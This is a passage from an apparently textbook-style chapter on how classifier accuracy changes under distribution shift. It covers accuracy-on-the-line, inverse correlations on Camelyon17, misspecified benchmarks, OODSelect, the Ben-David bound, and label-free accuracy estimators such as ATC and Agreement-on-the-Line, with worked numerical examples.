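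In moderation, users also react to the classifier. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes how they adopt coded language and choose new targets to avoid detection. The overall mix of posts may hardly change while the classifier misses more of the toxic ones. Suppose 5% of posts are toxic and the share that the classifier catches falls from 80% to 50%. If its accuracy on other posts stays the same, its overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, although it now misses two and a half times as many toxic posts. A platform that tracks only overall accuracy could easily overlook this, so it also needs to check regularly how many toxic posts the classifier misses.

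## Predicting accuracy on the new population from accuracy on the old

Developers often have to choose between models before they have labelled data from the new population. The obvious choice is the model with the highest accuracy on source data. This works if the models' accuracy ranking stays roughly the same on the new population, even if all of them lose accuracy there.

Early evidence that accuracy on the old population predicts accuracy on the new came from dataset reproductions, in which researchers build a second test set by following the procedure for the first as closely as they can. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. The new ImageNet test set is known as ImageNet-V2. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how small differences in how the new images were collected lowered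 accuracy substantially. But the ranking of the models largely held, and the old and new accuracies were almost perfectly correlated.

By then, developers had been comparing their models on the same test images for years. If the leading models were ahead because they had been repeatedly tuned to those images, they should have lost their lead on the new ones.

### Fitting a line across models

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other shifts. For each pair of populations, they trained many models on source data and measured each model's accuracy on new examples from both populations. They plotted each model's accuracy on one population against its accuracy on the other. They used more than 3,000 models in all, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

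The points fall closer to a straight line after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $A$, written $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, is the value of $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = A$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If $A_S$ and $A_T$ are a model's accuracies on the source and target populations, the line is

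$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + b$$

Suppose the slope $a$ is 1 and the intercept $b$ is −0.5. A model with 90% source accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 78%. A second model with 95% source accuracy has a probit of 1.64. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.14, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 87%. The second model's lead grows from five points on the source to nine on the target.

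Both models are exactly on the line, but the better model has a smaller transfer gap, 8 points instead of 12. Any method that raises source accuracy would shrink the gap in this example, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that a new training method protects against the shift.

Researchers use effective robustness to correct for this. It is a model's height above the line that they fitted to models trained only on source data:

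$$\text{effective robustness} = A_T - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + b\big)$$

A model with 90% accuracy on the source and 83% on the target would have an effective robustness of about 5 points. A model with 95% on the source and 87% on the target would have an effective robustness of zero, but a hospital should still prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes on the hospital's patients. Effective robustness is more useful for comparing training methods than for choosing a model.

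Fitting the line requires labelled target data to measure the accuracy of several models, although agreement between models can sometimes replace the labels. A line fitted at one hospital may also be wrong for another. If the intercept were −1 instead of −0.5, for example, the same two models would score about 61% and 74%. Without labels, a developer can at most hope that the models' ranking stays the same.

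### How closely models follow the line

The table gives some of the fits from Miller and colleagues. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed target scores that the line explains.

| Source and target | Number of models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 (same categories, different image source) | 949 | 0.991 |
| FMoW: satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
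| iWildCam: new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam: new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing how the models were trained also moved them along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10 and a reproduction of it, the researchers varied the models' settings, the length of training and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. More source data improved target accuracy, but only as much as the gain in source accuracy would predict.

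Even with a high $R^2$, the line may not show which of two similar models is better. The fits include some very weak models, and a wide range of accuracies raises $R^2$. Suppose the transformed target scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With an $R^2$ of 0.984, a typical model is $0.5\sqrt{1-0.984}$, or about 0.06, from the line, which is 2.5 percentage points for a model near 50% accuracy. A developer choosing between two models with predicted accuracies one point apart could easily pick the worse one. With an $R^2$ of 0.536, the typical distance would be about 13 points.

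Nearly all of these results come from image data. There is less reason to expect a linear trend between old and new accuracy in tabular data, where Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and label often changes between populations.

Pretraining on other data can change the line relating accuracy on the two populations. In iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on camera-trap photographs. On the satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy on both populations but left the models on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet covers more varied viewpoints than the training cameras, which would help with new cameras but not with satellite images, since these are all taken from directly above.

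Models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10, without any training on CIFAR-10 images, also did worse on the reproduced test set than on the original, but their accuracy dropped less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on the original collection, and part from the new images being harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both sets.

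### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and there are two equally common classes. The inputs of one class are normally distributed around a point $\mu$ and those of the other around $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If $\theta$ is its list of weights and $\|\theta\|$ is the length of that list as a vector, its source accuracy satisfies

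$$\Phi^{-1}(A_S) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}$$

In the target population, the class centre becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is small when $d$ is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it. All the classifiers therefore fall close to one line. This line passes through the origin, so the theory does not explain a nonzero intercept like the −0.5 in the earlier example.

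The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. That condition fails when the shift changes a shortcut the models learned to use. If the markers on X-rays are different at a new hospital, for example, the models that rely on them most will tend to lose the most accuracy.

The line can also disappear when the shift adds equal noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images.

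### The spread on Camelyon17

The tumour slides in Camelyon17 are the clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* to the pattern that accuracy on the old population predicts accuracy on the new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital, so accuracy on the training hospitals was almost useless for choosing between them.

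The spread remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Some of the spread in target accuracy on Camelyon17 may come from testing on so few slides. The target hospital supplied only ten, and patches from the same slide look alike, so a model that mishandles one slide gets thousands of patches wrong together. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a small set of images. Target accuracy varied much more when they used such copies for the test set than when they used them for training. Testing on more slides from the same hospital would help to show how much of the spread on Camelyon17 comes from the small number of slides.

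### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Higher source accuracy can also accompany lower accuracy on the new population. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

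For nearly all of the ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Because accuracies at the training hospitals covered only a narrow range, the researchers also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that encourages them to rely on different features. The accuracies of these classifiers covered a wider range, which made the inverse relation much clearer. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell, as if the classifiers had begun to overfit to the training hospitals.

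Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such patterns because of how those studies selected models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers given standard training for ten epochs, and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared. The remaining models had similar source accuracies but widely varying target accuracies, as an earlier large study had found.

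Researchers often keep only the version of each model with the best source accuracy, which has a similar effect. If they discard every version below 98% on the source, they can't discover that some versions with 96% did better on the target.

Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to different degrees, in four of the five other datasets they examined. These experiments used standard training and well-known variations of it, so the result does not depend on classifiers deliberately made to differ. The four included waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and the collection of research-paper titles from *Wild-Time*. In these two datasets, source accuracy and target accuracy peaked at different stages of training, which is another reason to use separate shifted data, instead of source data, to decide when to stop training.

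The study can't show how common inverse relations are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. Nor does it show that high accuracy at a new hospital requires lower accuracy at the old ones. On Camelyon17, the best methods at the time used additional knowledge of the task to exceed both the highest source accuracy and the highest target accuracy in these experiments.

### Whether a benchmark with a line can test for shortcuts

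Some researchers have taken the usual positive correlation between source and target accuracy as evidence that shortcuts do little harm in practice. They reason that if shortcuts did much harm, the models that gained most from them on source data would do worse on target data.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a benchmark on which source and target accuracy rise together doesn't contain the harmful change in shortcuts it is supposed to test. They call such a benchmark "misspecified" because a model that relies on every correlation in the training data can still get an excellent score.

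A benchmark tests reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts become harmful in the target data. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), this requires either the correlation between shortcut and label to reverse in the target population or the shortcut's signal to become sufficiently weak compared with its noise.

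An example shows why slightly weakening the shortcut is not enough. Suppose half of all patients are sick. At every hospital, a real sign of disease averages +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At the old hospital, a shortcut has the same averages and standard deviation, and its noise is independent of the real sign's. A model that uses only the real sign classifies about 84% of patients correctly at any hospital, while a model that adds the sign and the shortcut together classifies about 92% correctly at the old hospital. The table shows what happens at a new hospital where only the shortcut's averages have changed.

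| Shortcut's average in sick patients (the opposite in healthy ones) | Accuracy using both | Accuracy using only the real sign |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (unchanged) | 92% | 84% |
| +0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0 (no relation to disease) | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

The two models are equally accurate when the shortcut's average is about +0.41. Even if the shortcut loses half its strength, the model that uses it is still more accurate at the new hospital, so a benchmark with this shift would favour the model that relies on it. More noise can have the same effect as a weaker signal. If the shortcut's averages stay at +1 and −1, the model that uses it becomes the less accurate of the two once the shortcut's standard deviation exceeds about 1.73.

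In the same example, accuracy on the new population can also rise and then fall as source accuracy rises, as in some of the Camelyon17 results. If the shortcut's average drops to +0.3 in the new population, a model that ignores the shortcut is right 84% of the time there. Giving the shortcut 30% as much weight as the real sign raises that accuracy to 85%, but giving it equal weight lowers it to 82%. Both increases in weight raise source accuracy.

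Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They predicted an outcome from one causal feature and several non-causal ones. A model that used all the features did better than one that used only the causal feature when the features' relations to the outcome stayed the same, but worse when the non-causal relations changed sign.

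Machlanski and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling result by Nastl and Hardt, who found that models restricted to causal features transferred worse on tabular benchmarks than models using every feature. In three of those datasets, many non-causal features kept nearly the same relation to the outcome, while several features classified as causal changed the most. They also point out that a feature need not cause an outcome to predict it reliably. Symptoms don't cause a disease, for example, but a diagnostic model that excluded them would lose useful information.

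Experiments with text classifiers confirm that a reversed shortcut can overturn the ranking of models. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares standard training with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. The experiments combined three datasets with three ways of creating a shortcut, then reversed the shortcut in the target data. In all nine combinations, invariant risk minimization was less accurate on source data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, and more accurate on target data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Choosing by source accuracy would have selected the wrong method every time. However, the shortcuts were artificial and deliberately reversed, so the results don't show how often this happens in real data.

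Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a shortcut's relation to the label. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), reports that they also advise preferring benchmarks without this pattern and not averaging results across datasets, since the average can hide important differences.

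Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it is for. A benchmark that rewards the old shortcuts can correctly show which model will make the fewest mistakes at a hospital where those shortcuts still work. It will pick the wrong model for a hospital where they fail, for example because patients with a collapsed lung have not yet received the chest tube that the model learned to recognise. The argument that these benchmarks are misspecified is therefore strongest when they are used as evidence that a model is safe from shortcuts in general.

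The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated, and that larger datasets do not fix this and may make it worse. A small number of independent test cases can also scatter the points, as may have happened with Camelyon17. Selecting benchmarks only because they lack a line could favour noisy ones, so it is worth checking which features changed.

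### Searching for examples that break the line

Even when target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy across a benchmark, models with higher source accuracy may do worse on some of its examples. Suppose three models have source accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and the target test has ten images. The models get 2, 4 and 6 right on six of the images, and 3, 2 and 1 right on the other four. Overall target accuracy rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, while accuracy on the group of four falls from 75% to 50% to 25%.

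Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed an algorithm called OODSelect to search for such groups. It starts with a table $Z$ that has a row for each model and a column for each target example, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A list $s$ has an entry for each example, equal to 1 if the example is in the selected group and 0 if not. For a group of $S$ examples, the accuracy of model $i$ is

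$$A_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j$$

The aim is to choose the $S$ examples that make the correlation between the models' source accuracies and these new accuracies as low as possible, after a probit transform of both. There are far too many possible groups to try them all. The algorithm therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values gradually to minimise

$$\text{correlation} + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

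The second term, a penalty with weight $\lambda$, keeps the group close to the chosen size. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and kept each model's predictions fixed while the algorithm changed the selection of examples.

The largest group relative to the size of its dataset came from chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, and were tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 target images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a group of the same size, which is weaker but still clearly negative.

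The next table uses figures from the appendix to show, for each dataset, the largest group that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The random and most-misclassified columns are for comparison groups of the same size. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of accuracies, which reduces the influence of a few extreme models.

| Target data | Selected examples | All | Selected | Random | Most misclassified | Selected, by rank |
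|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital with 146,722 patches | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| VLCS: photographs from a new collection | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital with 129,838 patches | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
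| Terra Incognita: animals at a new location | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| PACS: sketches, after training on other styles | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The two complete Camelyon17 sets show strong correlations, whereas Miller and colleagues found no clear trend. These findings may not conflict, because the complete sets use different target hospitals from the one in the standard test, which supplied 85,054 patches. The rank correlations for the complete sets are lower, at 0.81 and 0.48, so very weak models may account for some of the apparent linear trend.

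### What the controls establish

The algorithm selects examples that break the linear trend, so a negative correlation among the models used for selection would be weak evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations. The negative correlations in the table come from this last group, so they do not simply reflect chance errors in the models used for selection.

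Many of the models had similar designs, so the held-out models could still resemble the others. In another test, the researchers used some families of models to select the examples and different families to produce the results. The correlation on chest X-rays changed in strength but remained negative.

Random groups of the same size kept almost the same positive correlation as the full data, so reducing the number of examples can't explain the reversal.

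Comparing OODSelect's groups with groups of the most-misclassified examples tests whether it merely finds difficult or badly labelled examples. On chest X-rays, the most-misclassified groups of up to 20,000 images had correlations between −0.44 and 0, while the selected groups of 2,500 to 20,000 images had correlations of −0.95 or lower. The correlation of exactly zero for the smallest difficult groups is uninformative, probably because every model got every example wrong. The large groups are more informative. At 55,000 images, the correlation for the most-misclassified group was 0.84, so difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation in the selected group.

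This control is less convincing for the VLCS and Terra Incognita groups in the table, where the difference between the selected and most-misclassified examples is within the margin of error. The difference is clearer in smaller groups, such as one of 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, where the correlation was −0.77 for the selected examples and −0.24 for the most-misclassified ones.

The rank correlations further weaken two of the results. They are positive for the PACS sketches and one of the Camelyon17 hospitals, so the negative correlations there may depend on a few extreme models. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using ranks does not change their conclusions. That is true for chest X-rays and CivilComments but not for these two groups.

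The controls provide good evidence that some benchmarks contain large groups of examples on which better source models consistently do worse, but they don't establish that shortcuts are the reason. On chest X-rays, the selected images differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. One category of abnormality in the lining of the lungs was also more common among the selected images (68% compared with 61%). These differences are real, but they describe the group only loosely, and none identifies a feature that the models misused.

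In the selected group, 39% of X-rays had no finding, almost the same as the 38% in the full set. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the better source models predict fewer abnormalities, which would help with healthy patients and hurt with sick ones. If that were the reason, the selected group would consist mostly of one class.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text, without training them on the benchmarks. On the selected examples, these models' source and target accuracies were positively correlated, at 0.62 to 1.00. This would make sense if the inverse relation came from something the other models learned from the source data. But the vision-language models may have seen all of these public datasets during pretraining. It would also be useful to run OODSelect on new data from the source population, since finding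 a large group of examples with the inverse relation there would mean that it doesn't require a shift.

Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of example, but in the conference version they write that it "can be" one. The later wording fits the evidence better, given how much the results vary between datasets.

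A negative correlation also shows the direction of a relation but not its size. Suppose one model is 2 points less accurate than another on 77% of patients and 20 points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher, and a hospital could reasonably prefer it if the errors were equally serious. If the 77% included most of the urgent cases, the hospital might choose the other model. To decide, the hospital needs the accuracy of both models in each group and a way to recognise the groups before the diagnosis is known.

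## Bounds and estimates without labels from the new population

A new hospital usually has thousands of patient scans before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy on a target population using only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

Without further assumptions, it is impossible to estimate a model's accuracy on a new population from unlabelled data. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a shadow, and 40% of the new hospital's scans show one. Suppose also that every patient there with a clear scan is healthy. If every shadow is the disease, the model's accuracy is 100%, but if every shadow is a harmless scar, its accuracy is 60%. The scans look the same in both cases.

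Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target population unless the assumptions about the shift fix $P(y \mid x)$ there. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data.

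The scan finding from earlier occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. At a clinic where half the patients are ill, a model that diagnoses the disease whenever the finding is present is right 85% of the time. Suppose 13.5% of patients at a new site have the finding. Under label shift, 5% of them are ill and the model's accuracy is 89.5%. Under covariate shift, patients with and without the finding keep the risks they had at the clinic (89% and 18%), so about 28% are ill and the accuracy is 82.8%. It is impossible to tell from the unlabelled scans which answer is right.

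### The Ben-David bound

Even if the target error is unknown, it may be possible to limit how large it could be. The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a task with two labels, let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a model $h$ on the source and target populations. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models that the developer is choosing from, such as all linear classifiers. Then for every model in the class,

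$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The middle term measures how far apart the two populations are, as far as models in this class are concerned:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_S(h \neq h') - P_T(h \neq h')\big|$$

Any two models in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of models.

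The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, $h^*$, which is the model in the class for which that sum is lowest. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class does well on both populations, and training on source data alone is unlikely to produce a model that does well on the target.

The bound follows from combining three facts. First, $h$ can be wrong on the target population only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two models disagree. Second, their disagreement rate on the target population exceeds their rate on the source population by at most half the divergence. Third, they can disagree on the source population only where one of them is wrong.

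Developers can measure the source error and can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ includes an error on the target population. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that quantifying $\lambda$ usually takes at least some target labels. In the shadows example, the source error and the divergence are the same whether the shadows are disease or scars, and only $\lambda$ differs.

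To estimate the divergence, researchers train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. Strictly, this classifier must mark the inputs on which two particular models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, half the divergence is $1 - 2e$, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right.

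The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose the source error is 5%, $\lambda$ is 4% and the best classifier identifies which population an example came from 70% of the time. The divergence term is then 40%, and the bound is 5% + 40% + 4% = 49%, about the error rate of a coin toss. Networks can recognise the source of a chest X-ray about 99% of the time, as described earlier, and the divergence term alone would be about 98% for a class that flexible.

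The divergence in these bounds depends on the worst pair of models in the class, which may have nothing to do with the model in question. A tumour detector might ignore stain colour, but a difference in stain would still raise the bound on its error if other models in the class respond to colour. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) add in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that such bounds become looser as the shift grows and don't match the trends observed in practice.

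*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the divergence is also hard to estimate because it requires a search for the most extreme pair of models. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so they use an approximation. A classifier that falls short of the best makes the divergence look too small, so the resulting figure may not be a true upper bound.

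Their full theorem also includes an allowance for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. A linear classifier with 99 features has a VC dimension of 100. With 100,000 inputs from each population and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance for this small model is already 0.63.

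The bound is more useful for understanding when transfer can work than for deciding whether to use a particular model. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a more recent approach, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learning algorithm must either produce a model with low target error or reject the target data.

### Average thresholded confidence

Other methods estimate the accuracy itself, without a guarantee. The simplest averages the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted label. This works only if the model is still calibrated on the target population, which it often isn't.

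Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require the confidence to equal the chance of being right. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy and its confidence in each case on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy.
3. Count the share of unlabelled target cases above the same threshold. This is the estimate of target accuracy.

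For example, suppose a model is right on eight of ten source scans, and its confidences on the ten were 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.72 leaves eight scans above it, matching the number the model got right, though the two below it don't have to be the two it got wrong. On ten scans from the new hospital, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.54. Six are above 0.72, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the confidences would give 77%.

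A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the labels. After recalibration on source data, this variant's average error was 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, 1.6 on Amazon reviews and 2.7 on the satellite images in FMoW. The errors were much larger, 6.6 to 18.3 points, on four datasets whose test images included new subtypes of the training categories. The other methods Garg and colleagues tested did even worse on these four datasets.

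ATC assumes that the confidence threshold that matches the source accuracy also matches the target accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, provided that only the shortcut's correlation with the label changes. If the reliable feature's strongest values disappear from the target population, ATC can overestimate accuracy even in this model. The impossibility result also applies to ATC. A model is equally confident about a shadow whether disease or a scar caused it, so ATC would give the same estimate in both cases.

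### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues use several models instead of one. Fitting the line that relates source and target accuracy requires target labels, but checking whether two models give the same answer does not. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line.

The simpler method in "Agreement-on-the-Line", ALine-S, measures how often each pair of models agrees on source inputs and on target inputs. It applies the probit transform to these rates, fits a line and uses the line to convert each model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

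Suppose models A and B agree on 90% of source scans and 80% of target scans, while A and C agree on 80% and 67%. The probits of these rates are 1.28 and 0.84 for the first pair and 0.84 and 0.44 for the second. The line through these two points has a slope of about 0.91 and an intercept of about −0.33. If A's source accuracy is 92%, its probit is 1.41. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.95, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 83%. In practice, the line should be fitted to many more pairs.

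A second method, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on target data. Let $G_S$ and $G_T$ be the agreement rates of models $h$ and $h'$ on the two populations, and let $a$ be the fitted slope. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_T(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(A_T(h'))}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G_T) + a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_S(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(A_S(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G_S)\right]$$

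Every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and three or more models give enough equations to solve for every target accuracy.

The table shows how well each line fitted and the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Target data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
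| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Developers can tell when not to trust this method's estimates by checking how well the agreement rates fit a line. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, the rates did not follow a clear line and the errors were larger. The method also doesn't require a large collection of models. With versions saved during a single training run, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

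The estimates can still be wrong when the fit is good. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.84 while the slope for accuracy was 0.77, and the estimates were off by nearly four points. Finding this difference required labels. For other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, the lines for agreement and accuracy generally don't match.

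The method also assumes that the models don't all make the same new mistakes. If every model classifies every shadow as disease, they will agree perfectly at a hospital where the shadows are scars, even though they are all wrong.

### Which estimators rank models correctly

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the estimated scores and the models' true target accuracies. This tests whether an estimator can help choose between models, so an estimator could get a perfect correlation even if all its estimates were 20 points too high.

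Nine of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had often used to test such methods. Results on natural shifts were much less consistent. ATC, agreement on the line, neighbourhood invariance (NI) and COTT did best overall. NI measures how often a model gives the same answer to slightly altered copies of an input. COTT compares the model's predictions on target data with the label frequencies in the source data. The table shows their rank correlations on some of the datasets.

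| Target data | ATC | Agreement | NI | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The last three rows show subpopulation shifts with strong shortcuts, where the target data come only from the group on which models do worst. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the target group is blond men. Most blond people in the training data are women, so the models learned to associate blond hair with women. They often misclassify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. An estimator that uses confidence to estimate accuracy will then favour the wrong models.

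To check whether shortcuts were responsible, Yu and colleagues tested five of the estimators on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using one category of object at a time. These groups had no strong shortcut, and the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This rules out the simpler explanation that those five methods fail whenever all the target cases have the same label. But PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

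COTT was not among the five. It assumes that label frequencies change little, but every person in CelebA's target group is blond, so its failure there may be due more to label shift than to confident mistakes.

A hospital can't tell from unlabelled data whether its situation is like ImageNet-V2 or like CheXpert. It would need to know something about the shortcuts its models use and whether those shortcuts still work on its patients.

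### Detecting a shift and detecting a loss

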